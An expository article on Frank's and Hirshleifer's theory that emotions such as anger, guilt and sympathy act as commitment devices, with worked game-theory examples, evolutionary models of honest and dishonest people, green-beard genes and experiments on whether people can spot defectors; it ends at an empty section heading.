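# Frank and Hirshleifer on emotions as commitment devices

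## Why some threats and promises are not believed, and Hirshleifer's answer

The commitment theory of emotions draws on economics and evolutionary biology to explain why people have feelings such as anger, guilt and sympathy, which often lead them to act against their own interests. Two American economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, developed it in the 1980s. They argued that such feelings can benefit the people who have them. Someone known to be quick to anger can make believable threats that a calmer person could not, and someone who would feel wretched after cheating can make believable promises that a more calculating person could not. Acting on such a feeling harms the person, but by then others may already have changed their behaviour, and the benefit of that change can outweigh the harm.

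### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when someone would gain by binding themselves now to an act they will later have reason not to do. Threats and promises both create this problem. Reed and DeScioli (2017) explain in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* that, in game theory, a promise commits a person to a cooperative act even though a selfish one would benefit them more. A threat commits a person to harming someone who does not comply, even if the threatener suffers too. Either is credible if others have good reason to expect the speaker to carry it out, and words alone do not give them that reason because anyone can say them.

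In the best-known illustration, from *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both can see that once he is free he will have no reason to keep the promise, however sincerely he makes it. In Frank's retelling, the kidnapper reluctantly concludes that he must kill him. The prisoner needs a way to give up his freedom to talk. Schelling suggested that he confess to something shameful enough for blackmail, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. Such a secret is a commitment device, which is anything inside or outside a person that makes a threat or promise credible. It is not a very practical one, and Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, asks how many victims have anything as awful as a kidnapping to confess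 to.

The standard example for threats is the stolen briefcase in the preface to Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988). Jones owns a leather briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones will get it back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so he gains nothing by making an example of Smith. If Jones thinks only of money, he will drop the matter, because going to court would leave him $100 worse off than doing nothing. Smith will take the briefcase if he knows this. But if Smith knows that Jones would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go to court.

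Jones's anger doesn't have to be overwhelming for this to work. Frank compares an emotion to a tax on acting against it. An angry person can let the matter go, but then has to live with the resentment, so Jones only has to mind the resentment more than losing another $100. The anger doesn't have to deter everyone either. If thieves always rob a calculating Jones, he loses $200 each time, while an angry Jones loses $300 whenever someone robs him anyway, so his temper pays as long as it prevents more than one theft in three. Sometimes anger prevents nothing, as with the Hatfields and the McCoys, whose feud opens Frank's first chapter. The two families, who lived on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, killed one another for over 35 years, each attack avenging the one before.

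The simplest form of the promise problem is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which two people play once, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose, for illustration, that each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way earn 1 each when they could have had 3. Talking beforehand does not solve this, because a player who has secured the other's cooperation still earns more by defecting. Schelling's essay contains a game with this structure, and he concluded that the players "must trust each other or be able to make enforceable promises".

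Threats and promises are easier to believe when people expect to meet again. As Schelling pointed out, the value of future dealings can outweigh what either party would gain by cheating today, and a threatener with a reputation to protect has a reason to follow through. Frank has Jones leave town to rule out these incentives, because the emotions are supposed to explain what happens without them.

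### From Schelling to Frank

Schelling's interest in binding oneself came out of negotiations over foreign aid. He had joined the Marshall Plan in 1948 and later reviewed aid proposals for the White House. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, argues that reading military concerns into the 1956 essay would be an anachronism. The essay reached a much wider audience in Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Most of the devices in it are external: a bet with a third party, an agent with rigid instructions, a public statement that would make retreat humiliating. But Schelling also considered temperament. He wrote that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the damage to himself, though this option was probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful". He also remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on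 your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Those asides contain much of the later theory, and several economists arrived at it separately. Frank says in his acknowledgements that he first sketched the idea in the winter of 1981 and believed it was new. He later found that Schelling had outlined it in a short paper of 1978, that George Akerlof had stated it more clearly in 1983, and that Hirshleifer had gone further still in 1984. Hirshleifer's working paper, dated August 1984, was published in 1987, the same year as Frank's first article on the subject, as *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Frank says his own contribution is to explain how other people can tell that someone has the emotion, a question he says his predecessors had not addressed.

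### Affections, passions and the last word

In each of these stories, the problem comes from whoever acts last. The freed prisoner decides whether to talk, and the robbed owner decides whether to sue. The other party has to act first, based on a guess about that decision. Hirshleifer assumed that the last mover has feelings and the first mover is entirely selfish, then examined whether those feelings would change the first mover's behavior.

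The answer depends partly on the kind of feeling. In *The Affections and the Passions*, Hirshleifer (1993) distinguishes affections from passions. Affections are stable patterns of goodwill or ill will towards particular people, while passions are responses to friendly or unfriendly acts. A mother's love for her son is an affection, while gratitude for a favour and rage at a theft are passions.

Passions are the simpler case. Take the prisoner's dilemma above and let the players move in turn. If the last mover is selfish, the first mover will get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the first mover defects and both finish with 1. If the last mover instead feels gratitude and anger, and repays kindness with kindness and harm with harm, the first mover gets 3 by cooperating and still gets 1 by defecting. The first mover therefore cooperates out of self-interest, and the last mover finishes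 with 3 instead of 1. The grateful player does give up 2 at the final step, by accepting 3 for keeping faith when betrayal would bring 5. But a first mover who expected betrayal would not have given a selfish player the chance to get 5. Only gratitude changes the outcome in this example, because a selfish player would also answer defection with defection. Anger matters in cases like the briefcase, where retaliation is expensive.

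Hirshleifer's account differs slightly from Schelling's, in which a person commits by leaving the other side the last chance to avoid a collision. Hirshleifer's emotional player still has the last move, but the player's feelings determine how they will use it.

Affections work less directly, because lasting goodwill does not depend on what the other person has just done. Hirshleifer took his central example from the Chicago economist Gary Becker, who argued in the 1970s that a selfish child with a benevolent parent will often act in the interest of the whole family. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem. In an invented example, a child chooses between option A, which gives the child 60 and the parent 100, and option B, which gives the child 50 and the parent 150. If the parent shares nothing, a selfish child picks A. If the parent will afterwards split the family's money equally, the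 child picks B, because the child then ends up with 100 instead of 80. But if the parent makes the gift before the child chooses, the child picks A again.

| What the parent does | If the child picks A | If the child picks B | Child's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | Child 60, parent 100 | Child 50, parent 150 | A |
| Shares equally afterwards | Child 80, parent 80 | Child 100, parent 100 | B |
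| Hands over 50 beforehand | Child 110, parent 50 | Child 100, parent 100 | A |

When the parent will share income after the child chooses, the child cares about the total, which is 200 under B and 160 under A, rather than their own income. The parent has not threatened or promised anything. If the parent instead gives the child, before the choice, the same amount that the sharing parent gives under B, the child has no reason to care about the total, and the parent ends up with only 50.

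That last row is roughly the situation of King Lear, who divides his kingdom between two daughters and then depends on their kindness. Hirshleifer had already made this point against Becker in a short 1977 article, "Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism", whose subtitle refers to the importance of having the last word. He returned to Lear in 1993 as a case where benevolence fails to produce cooperation. The rotten kid theorem therefore holds only under certain conditions. The parent must act after the child, and must care enough and have enough left to keep giving whichever option the child picks.

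Affection, unlike passion, makes it hard for people to punish each other. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* notes that altruism weakens the punishment for defecting from cooperation. The parent who shares equally tops up the child's income even after the child has picked A, and could not credibly threaten to do otherwise.

### Feeling better and doing better

The example also shows why Hirshleifer was not satisfied with emotions that merely please the people who have them. Becker's models assign people some level of altruism without explaining it. Hirshleifer, as Collins describes him in *Economics from a biological viewpoint*, was impatient with this. He thought economists should explain where preferences come from, and that the explanation lay in their effect on fitness. According to the 1993 article, an emotional player can survive evolutionary competition with selfish rational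 players only if the emotion raises the player's material payoff, not just the player's satisfaction.

Oddly enough, the parent who shares equally does not pass. That parent ends with 100, exactly what a parent with no feelings would have kept when the child picked A, and the entire material gain goes to the child. A slightly less generous parent does better. One who wants the child to have 45 per cent of the total still induces the choice of B, since the child then compares 90 with 72, and is left with 110. A parent who wants the child to have 60 per cent gets B as well, but keeps only 80. Benevolence can therefore be profitable in moderate amounts and ruinous in larger ones, even when it succeeds in changing the child's behaviour. (For real parents the sum is more forgiving, because a child's success also carries the parent's genes forward. Between strangers it is not.)

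Passions have to meet the same standard, and Hirshleifer's result for them was discouraging. He considered a player who follows what he called the Silver Rule, treating others as they treat him. The rule is related to Tit for Tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In evolutionary competition, Silver Rule players lose to rational selfish players unless they have a high enough chance of detecting that an opponent is selfish.

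A small calculation, again with invented numbers and much simpler than a full evolutionary model, gives a sense of how high. It returns to the prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, in a population half Silver Rule and half selfish. It assumes that Silver Rule players always cooperate with each other, and that they spot a selfish opponent with probability *q* and then defect. Their average payoff is 1.5 + 0.5*q*, and the selfish players' average is 3 − 2*q*. With no detection, the selfish players earn twice as much. The two break even at *q* = 0.6. If nearly everyone follows the Silver Rule, detecting half of the selfish players is enough. When Silver Rule players are rare, they have to detect almost all of them, because they meet too few of their own kind to offset the losses from their mistakes.

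In the briefcase story, Smith, the selfish party, had to know about Jones's temper. Here the emotional party has to read the selfish one. Among strangers, a disposition to reciprocate benefits the person who has it only if each side can read the other to some extent, and Frank's model of honest people among cheats starts from that requirement.

### What promises add and threats move

The theory treats threats and promises as two uses of the same mechanism, but they affect the players' combined payoff differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, a believable promise raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. In the kidnapping, it saves the victim's life and spares the kidnapper a murder he does not want to commit. Both sides have reason to want the promise to be credible.

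A threat often just decides who gets what, as in most of Schelling's bargaining examples. In one, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, shows the seller the bet, and gets the house for $16,000. The bet moves up to $4,000 from the seller to the buyer without creating any value. Jones's temper likewise lets him keep a briefcase that Smith would otherwise have. But a threat can increase the total value when it prevents waste. In one of Frank's examples, which Ridley retells, a neighbour lets his cattle stray into a farmer's wheat, where the damage may well exceed what the cattle gain. The farmer's anger would deter the neighbour just as well, though, if the damage were trivial.

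Threats and promises also differ in when they have to be carried out. Del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, lists among the puzzles of commitment that once a commitment has succeeded, the person who made it no longer has any interest in fulfilling it. This is the usual situation with promises, because a promise that works must then be kept, whereas a threat that works requires nothing more. Schelling wrote, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment", and added that a threat could hardly be too large so long as people believed it. A fierce temper may therefore do its owner little harm among calm neighbours. When both sides have one, neither gains much of an advantage, and any provocation that does occur can do both of them great harm. Hirshleifer's test does not rule out such tempers, because it compares the payoffs of individuals,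 and an emotion can pass it without making the group as a whole better off.

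## Frank's model of honest people among cheats

In *Passions within Reason*, Frank uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to examine whether people who never cheat can do as well as people who cheat whenever it pays. Two people earn 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the partner gets nothing. Some people always cooperate and the rest always defect. Whichever type earns more becomes a larger share of the next generation.

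### Paying to find an honest partner

Let *h* be the share of cooperators, and suppose that nobody can tell the types apart. Everyone then meets a cooperator with probability *h*. Cooperators earn 4*h* on average, and defectors earn 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 4*h* + 2. Defectors always earn 2 more, so they take over, and in the end everyone earns 2. If the types are easy to tell apart, cooperators take over instead. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators then deal only with each other and earn 4, while defectors can deal only with each other and earn 2.

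To get a population with both types, Frank lets cooperators recognise each other if they spend time and effort finding out a partner's disposition. He sets this scrutiny cost at 1. A cooperator who checks finds another cooperator and keeps 4 − 1 = 3, while one who trusts whoever comes along earns 4*h*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when *h* is below 0.75.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people are cooperators. Cooperators don't check, so they earn 3.6 while defectors earn 5.6, and the share of cooperators falls. If only 60 per cent are cooperators, the cooperators do check, and they earn 3 while defectors earn 2, so their share rises. From either side the population moves back towards 75 per cent. It stays near that level without settling, because no mixture gives the two types equal payoffs. Cooperators earn about 3 on either side of 75 per cent, while defectors earn about 5 just above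 it and 2 just below it.

There are fewer cheats when checking a partner takes less off a cooperator's payoff. If checking takes off 0.4, the dividing line is at 90 per cent cooperators. The line drops to 50 per cent as the deduction rises to 2. Above 2, even a cooperator who checks earns less than the 2 that defectors get from each other, and cooperators die out.

This explanation of why some people cheat is specific to Frank's model. In *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, Carmichael (1995) agrees that a small increase in cheats would soon reverse itself in that model. But he points out that many other attractive evolutionary models have no small, stable share of cheats. Carmichael was criticizing the idea that sociopathy has an evolutionary origin, which he thought nobody could establish without definitive evidence about early human society.

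Frank's result also depends on people being free to choose their partners. If chance decides the pairs and nobody can walk away, someone who always cooperates gains nothing by spotting a cheat. A more flexible cooperator, who gives up 1 to check and defects against cheats, earns 4*h* + 2(1 − *h*) − 1, or 2*h* + 1. That is more than the cheats' 2 only when *h* is above 0.5, but in that range cooperators earn even more by skipping the check, and once they stop checking, cheats earn more than they do. With these payoffs, honesty dies out whatever the starting mixture.

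A flat scrutiny cost also makes it too easy for honest people to find each other when they are rare. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, describes the few honest people in a population of cheats as spending great effort to seek each other out, but in Frank's model they pay 1 whether half the population is honest or one person in a thousand. If they had to pay for each person they checked, they would need 1/*h* checks on average to find a partner. If each check cost 1, checking would never earn them more than trusting everyone. If each check cost 0.25, the honest share of the population would climb to about 93 per cent if it started above one-eighth. Below one-eighth, honest people would spend so much on searching that they earned less than the cheats.

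### Reading an uncertain signal

In the book's example, scrutiny is always accurate once someone has paid for it. The earlier article, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987), deals with signals that can mislead. It opens with the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar but helps a known blusher in situations that require trust. Binmore (2006) points out that the philosopher David Gauthier had already proposed much the same idea.

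Each person in this model has an observable feature *S*, which is the sum of an inherited component μ and a random component ε. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, gives breathing, posture, sweating and the movement of facial muscles as examples. Honest people have a higher μ, so they look more honest on average. But the two distributions overlap because of ε, so some cheats look more honest than some honest people. Koliofotis objects that Frank leaves out "false beards", which are cheats who inherit the honest type's μ.

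How far to trust someone depends both on the signal and on how common honesty is. If f_H(*S*) and f_D(*S*) are the probability densities of a given signal among honest and dishonest people, Bayes' rule gives

P(honest | *S*) = *h* f_H(*S*) / [*h* f_H(*S*) + (1 − *h*) f_D(*S*)].

Suppose 40 per cent of honest people and 10 per cent of cheats show a particular signal. In a group of 100 people of whom 20 are honest, 8 honest people and 8 cheats will show it, so the chance that someone showing it is honest is 0.5. If 50 of the 100 are honest, 20 honest people and 5 cheats will show it, and the chance rises to 0.8.

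Suppose people can also work alone and earn 2, the same as from mutual defection. An honest person earns 4 with an honest partner and nothing with a cheat, so a partnership is worth the risk only if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest. When a fifth of people are honest, the signal in the example is just reliable enough to justify a partnership. When half are honest, choosing a partner who shows the signal earns an honest person 3.2 on average. When only one person in a hundred is honest, the signal is worth acting on only if an honest person is at least 99 times as likely as a cheat to show it.

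The table gives a worked example with invented numbers. Honest and dishonest people's signals follow bell curves of equal width, and the honest average is two standard deviations higher. Since everyone prefers a partner who looks honest, people with equally strong signals pair off, and those whose signals are too weak earn 2.

| Share of honest people | Honest people who look good enough | Cheats who look good enough | Average payoff, honest | Average payoff, cheats |
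|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 62% | 5% | 2.75 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 3.23 | 2.45 |
| 95% | 99% | 68% | 3.87 | 4.23 |

Honest people and cheats earn the same when a little over 90 per cent of people are honest. Above that share, people accept almost any partner, so cheats earn more. Below it, honest people earn more, but only slightly more when they are very rare, because nine out of ten of them don't look honest enough for anyone to risk working with them.

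Even that small advantage comes from the far end of the bell curve, where a few people look so honest that they almost certainly are. If the best available signal were only four times as common among honest people as among cheats, nobody would act on it while fewer than a fifth of people were honest. Honest people would then earn 2, the same as cheats, and would not tend to spread. The model is therefore better at explaining how honesty survives than how it began.

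### Vengeance and the general case

Frank's model of honest people and cheats is one instance of what economists call the evolution of preferences, the problem of which feelings survive when only material payoffs count, as in Hirshleifer's test. The best-known general treatment is *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, in which people are paired at random to play a game. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, because an inefficient population can be invaded by newcomers who behave like everyone else towards the old types but cooperate with each other. If players cannot see each other's preferences, these newcomers cannot recognise their own kind, and any stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could earn more by acting differently. In the prisoner's dilemma,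 the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. The results mostly hold even when players see almost everything or almost nothing of each other's preferences.

Frank's model is about promises, but the same condition applies to threats. In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2006) explain that in large populations a taste for revenge can survive only if others can see it. They wanted to know what happens when others can see it imperfectly. In their game, the first player can stay out, which leaves both players with 0, or trust the second. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray the first, who loses 1 while the second gets 2. The first player can retaliate, but doing so lowers their own payoff further.

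Whether revenge deters betrayal depends on the strength of the desire for it, *v*, and on how much an avenger gives up to inflict one unit of harm, *c*. Friedman and Singh choose a form for this desire that makes an avenger give up exactly *v*, and so inflict harm of *v*/*c*. If *c* is 0.5, someone with a *v* of 0.75 inflicts harm of 1.5, which leaves the traitor with 0.5, less than the 1 from cooperating. Someone with a *v* of 0.25 inflicts harm of only 0.5, and the traitor is still better off than by cooperating. The desire for revenge deters betrayal only if *v* is greater than *c*.

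If people never made mistakes, any temper above that level would do equally well, because nobody would ever provoke it. But as Friedman and Singh note, a partner who means to cooperate may oversleep or get stuck in traffic. Revenge then harms the avenger without deterring anything, and the fiercer the temper, the greater the harm. So once accidents happen, a threat can be too large even if people believe it, which Schelling said was hardly possible. If a temper is only just strong enough, though, others will sometimes take it for weakness. The best vengeful temper is therefore somewhat above the minimum, and moderate errors in reading people help to keep it there.

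Having no temper is the other good option. A mild temper is worse than either, since it leads to revenge that harms the avenger without preventing betrayal. A calm population that changed in small steps would therefore have trouble becoming vengeful. Friedman and Singh find that, in the long run, either only calm people survive and nobody gains from trust, or calm and vengeful people live side by side and both gain.

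Rarity is a problem for vengeful people too. Suppose a vengeful person would take away everything a traitor gained, and a calm person would take away nothing. Betraying a vengeful person then brings 0, betraying a calm person brings 2, and cooperating brings 1, so a selfish partner cooperates only if the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to be vengeful. If people read tempers correctly four times out of five, a vengeful person is four times as likely as a calm one to look fierce. By the same arithmetic as before, a fierce look deters nobody until at least a fifth of the population is vengeful, assuming that calm people are as ready to trust as vengeful ones. People also cannot simply infer a temper from someone's willingness to risk trusting. Friedman and Singh note that their mixed outcome requires some direct perception of the person's type.

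### Commitment when players move in turn

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game for this theory. A selfish player defects even against someone who is sure to cooperate, so visible honesty doesn't improve a selfish partner's behaviour. It helps honest people only if they can leave and find each other. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, build on Frank's theory but, like Hirshleifer, use games in which one player moves after the other. In these games, a disposition can help its owner by changing what an existing partner does, even if nobody chooses a new partner and the players are unrelated and don't expect to meet again.

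One of their examples is the trust game, which is Friedman and Singh's game without the revenge. As with Hirshleifer's grateful last mover, if the first player can see that the second could not bring themselves to betray, both players get 1 instead of 0.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If the sum is $10, a responder who cares only about money will accept $1, and a proposer who knows this will offer no more. A responder who would be too insulted to take less than $4 gets $4, if the proposer knows this. The extra $3 comes out of the proposer's share. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that studies of cooperation often classify such rejections as pro-social behaviour, although a rejection leaves both players poorer.

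They also argue that commitment can evolve even when it harms the common good. Suppose that an extortionist demands $3 from each person he meets, and is visibly furious enough to destroy $10 of their property if they refuse, at a cost to himself of $1. Nine people in ten see that he means it and pay, while the tenth misjudges him and refuses. The extortionist gains $2.60 per encounter on average, so his temper benefits him, but the two parties together lose $1.10. Visible dispositions lead to efficiency for Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, but they do not here because the victims cannot respond in kind and some of them misread him.

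Akdeniz and van Veelen think commitment may also explain why humans cooperate more than other apes. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to the members of their groups as chimpanzees and gorillas are to theirs, and meet them again no more often, so neither kinship nor repetition explains the difference. But humans live by planning ahead and working together, which often requires one person to contribute before another does. This argument is stronger against kinship and repetition than it is for commitment, because humans differ from apes in other relevant ways, such as having language, which lets them gossip about cheats.

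The theory also fits some habits that are hard to explain if only actions matter. People care a good deal about sincerity, and about whether a friend would have done the same for them, even if the occasion never arose. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this second concern hypothetical reciprocity. It makes sense in a trust game, where the first player must decide before the other acts and can judge only by what the other seems likely to do.

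## Can the signs of honesty be faked?

Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger has to go by appearances, and cheats have good reason to look honest. Frank's argument therefore depends on a link between the outward signs of honesty and an honest disposition, though the link can be loose. In Frank's model some cheats look honest by chance, but this does little harm to the argument because their children do not inherit the look. The argument fails if some cheats can reliably look honest and pass that ability on to their children.

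### Green beards and false beards

Biologists knew of this problem before Frank wrote. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them recognise the mark in others, and makes them help anyone who has it, to their own disadvantage. Such a gene can spread even among people who share no other genes, because the help goes to copies of the gene. Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), made the mark a green beard, and biologists have called such genes green-beard genes ever since.

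Gardner and West (2010) show in *Greenbeards* that the gene spreads from any starting frequency as long as each act of help raises the recipient's payoff (by *b*) more than it lowers the helper's (by *c*). If a share *p* of the population carries the gene, a carrier gains *p*(*b* − *c*) on average. Frank's prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4. Carriers who cooperate only with each other earn 2 + 2*p* on average, while everyone else earns 2.

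Suppose a mutation produces a false beard, someone who has the mark but never helps. When everyone else is a true green beard and earns 4, the first false beard earns 6. Once half the population is false, true green beards earn 2 and false beards earn 4. False beards do better in every mixture, so they take over, and everyone ends up earning 2.

Gardner and West list Frank's 1987 article among several models of cooperation that implicitly rely on a green beard. In Frank's model, the false beards would be cheats who inherit the honest look. Koliofotis notes that Frank gives no reason for leaving them out.

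Frank later acknowledged the connection with green beards in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005). His defence, as Koliofotis reports it, is that the signs of emotion are too complex for cheats to evolve them easily. But the philosophers Joseph Heath and Catherine Rioux, to whom Koliofotis is replying, think cheats who show these signs are more likely to come from the honest population, because a descendant of honest people already has the signs and only has to lose the honesty.

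Most known green beards are in microbes. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single gene makes cells stick to one another, forming a cooperative group that excludes cells without the gene. Sticking is both the mark and the behaviour, so it is hard to see how a cell could keep the mark and drop the behaviour. Biologists have also found a few green beards in animals. Some male side-blotched lizards, for example, recognise each other by their blue throats and guard their mates together. Separate genes control the colour and the cooperation, but strong selection keeps the two together. Gardner and West doubt that green beards matter much in humans, because genes affect human behaviour less directly than they affect microbes' behaviour, which leaves more room for the mark and the behaviour to separate.

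### One emotion behind the sign and the act

Frank's book suggests why an emotion and its outward signs might go together in people. In his account, emotions first evolved for self-control. Suppose a shopkeeper can make $10 today by cheating a customer who would otherwise bring in $30 over the next year. Honesty would earn more, but the $10 comes sooner. Guilt is also immediate, so it helps the shopkeeper resist, which benefits him even if nobody else can see the guilt. The outward signs came later, as by-products of the emotion. Observers learned what they meant, and natural selection then refined them for communication between strangers.

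This order of events would help with the problem that honest people gain almost nothing from looking honest when they are very rare. If guilt spread because it preserved valuable relationships, honest people could already have been common when strangers began to read the signs of guilt. It also explains how the sign and the disposition became connected, but not why they would stay connected.

Koliofotis argues that the sign and the cooperative behaviour stay connected because one emotional mechanism causes both. He calls this the red-beard explanation and draws it as B ← E_M → S, where E_M is the mechanism, B the behaviour and S the sign. A mutation that made someone less cooperative would have to change the mechanism, which would also change the sign. For example, someone who stopped feeling sympathy would also stop looking sympathetic. People wouldn't gain by losing the emotion altogether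 either, because those who have it earn more than those who don't.

Biologists call a sign of this kind an index. The height of a tiger's scratch marks on a tree is an index of its size, because a small tiger cannot reach as high as a large one. An index can be reliable even if it takes little effort to produce and nobody punishes liars.

The argument depends on Koliofotis's stated assumption that every mutation that affects the behaviour acts through the shared mechanism. He considers whether the brain might instead have one mechanism for the expression and another for the act. He replies that evolution usually modifies existing structures, so the two would probably share parts, and a change in those parts would affect both. That is plausible, but a change in a part they did not share could still affect one without the other. Gardner and West calculated that a gene that suppressed the behaviour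 but left the mark alone would have an advantage however common it was and wherever in the genome it arose. The common cause would make false beards less likely to arise, but they would still have an advantage once they appeared.

A person can also feel the emotion, show it and cheat anyway. In Frank's view, an emotion only makes cheating less appealing, so sincere sympathy will not stop someone who stands to gain enough. People also show sympathy during a conversation, while the chance to cheat may come an hour later, when the other person has left. Someone whose sympathy is strong in company but fades quickly afterwards would look honest without faking anything, and would still be a bad partner.

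False beards might also fail to take over if observers adapt to them. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, mention a possible evolutionary arms race between deceptive signallers and sceptical observers, which could leave a population in which most pairs cooperate and a few people exploit their partners.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

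For Frank's theory to hold, a sign of honesty must predict what someone will do, other people must respond to it, and it must be difficult to fake. Experiments on human faces and conversations address these three separate questions.

The best-known experiment is by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993). They put 99 students who did not know each other into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The students knew that they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other member of their group, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. If both players cooperated, they earned $2 each, and if both defected, they earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each student also predicted what the other two would do.

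About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative and 26 per cent were defections. Students were right 81 per cent of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57 per cent of the time when they predicted defection. Overall, they were right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent if they had assigned the same mix of predictions at random. Someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74 per cent of the time, and the students did better than that by identifying some of the defectors.

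*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that people in earlier experiments predicted no better than the base rate. Frank and his co-authors thought smaller groups might explain why their students did better than people in one earlier study. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) tested whether the result held up. They ran three new studies, reanalysed an experiment by Jeannette Brosig, and combined these with the 1993 experiment and one by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues. Across the six studies, 702 participants made 1,368 predictions.

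They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

| Study | Participants | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig, reanalysed | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
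| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
| All six studies combined | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

People can therefore predict a stranger's choice better than chance, even when the stranger has a reason to mislead them. Some participants in the newer studies already knew each other, but excluding the cases known to involve acquaintances changed the results little. The results varied a good deal between studies, and the only study that clearly failed to find the effect had the largest groups. Sparks and colleagues left out players who said they would defect, because their partners always believed them.

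An odds ratio of 2.19 is modest. If people expected cooperation from 60 per cent of defectors, they would expect it from about 77 per cent of cooperators. A standard conversion puts the two groups a little under half a standard deviation apart, whereas the bell-curve example of Frank's model put them two standard deviations apart. With the smaller gap and an evenly split population, about 59 per cent of honest people and 41 per cent of cheats would look honest enough to trust, instead of 84 and 16 per cent. If only a fifth of the population were honest, fewer than one honest person in a hundred would look honest enough, instead of 62 in a hundred. The comparison is rough, because one choice in a laboratory is not the same as a fixed disposition, but it suggests that this much accuracy in reading people would help honest people mainly where they are already common.

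### Promises, small talk and lies

It is less clear what cues people were using in these experiments. When everyone knows about the game and can make promises, the task is partly to spot liars. To test whether people could spot defectors without that help, Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then decided whether to keep $3 or give it up so that another student would receive $6, and afterwards guessed what the others had done.

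The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their choices, but they were no better than chance at guessing how their partners had treated them. They got 109 of 206 guesses right, when chance would have produced about 108. People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Manson and colleagues also counted four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to untrustworthiness: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None predicted who would defect. Other researchers have reported some success with games they did not announce in advance, so the question remains open. But unannounced games matter most to Frank's theory, because an honest disposition should show even when nobody is making promises.

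People may also predict well without reading any sign of character. In Manson and colleagues' experiment, 87 per cent of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to the same partner. If two people get on well and both decide to cooperate, each will predict correctly by assuming that the other will do the same. This assumption did not help these students, but it could help people who have discussed the game and reached an understanding.

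In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher argue that many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to, and that this makes their choices predictable. In their experiments, people predicted others' choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. The cooperative disposition therefore failed Hirshleifer's test, which counts only material payoffs. Most of the experiments discussed here also give people little chance to act on what they detect. Frank's model needs honest people to be able to refuse a partner, but Sparks and colleagues, for instance, did not invite anyone to do so.

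Research on lie detection has found similar results. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They accepted 61 per cent of true statements as true, but also 53 per cent of lies. That is an odds ratio of about 1.4, compared with 2.19 for predicting cooperation. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and half an hour of conversation gives people more evidence than a short recording does, but neither figure suggests that dishonesty is easy to see.

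### Smiles and angry faces

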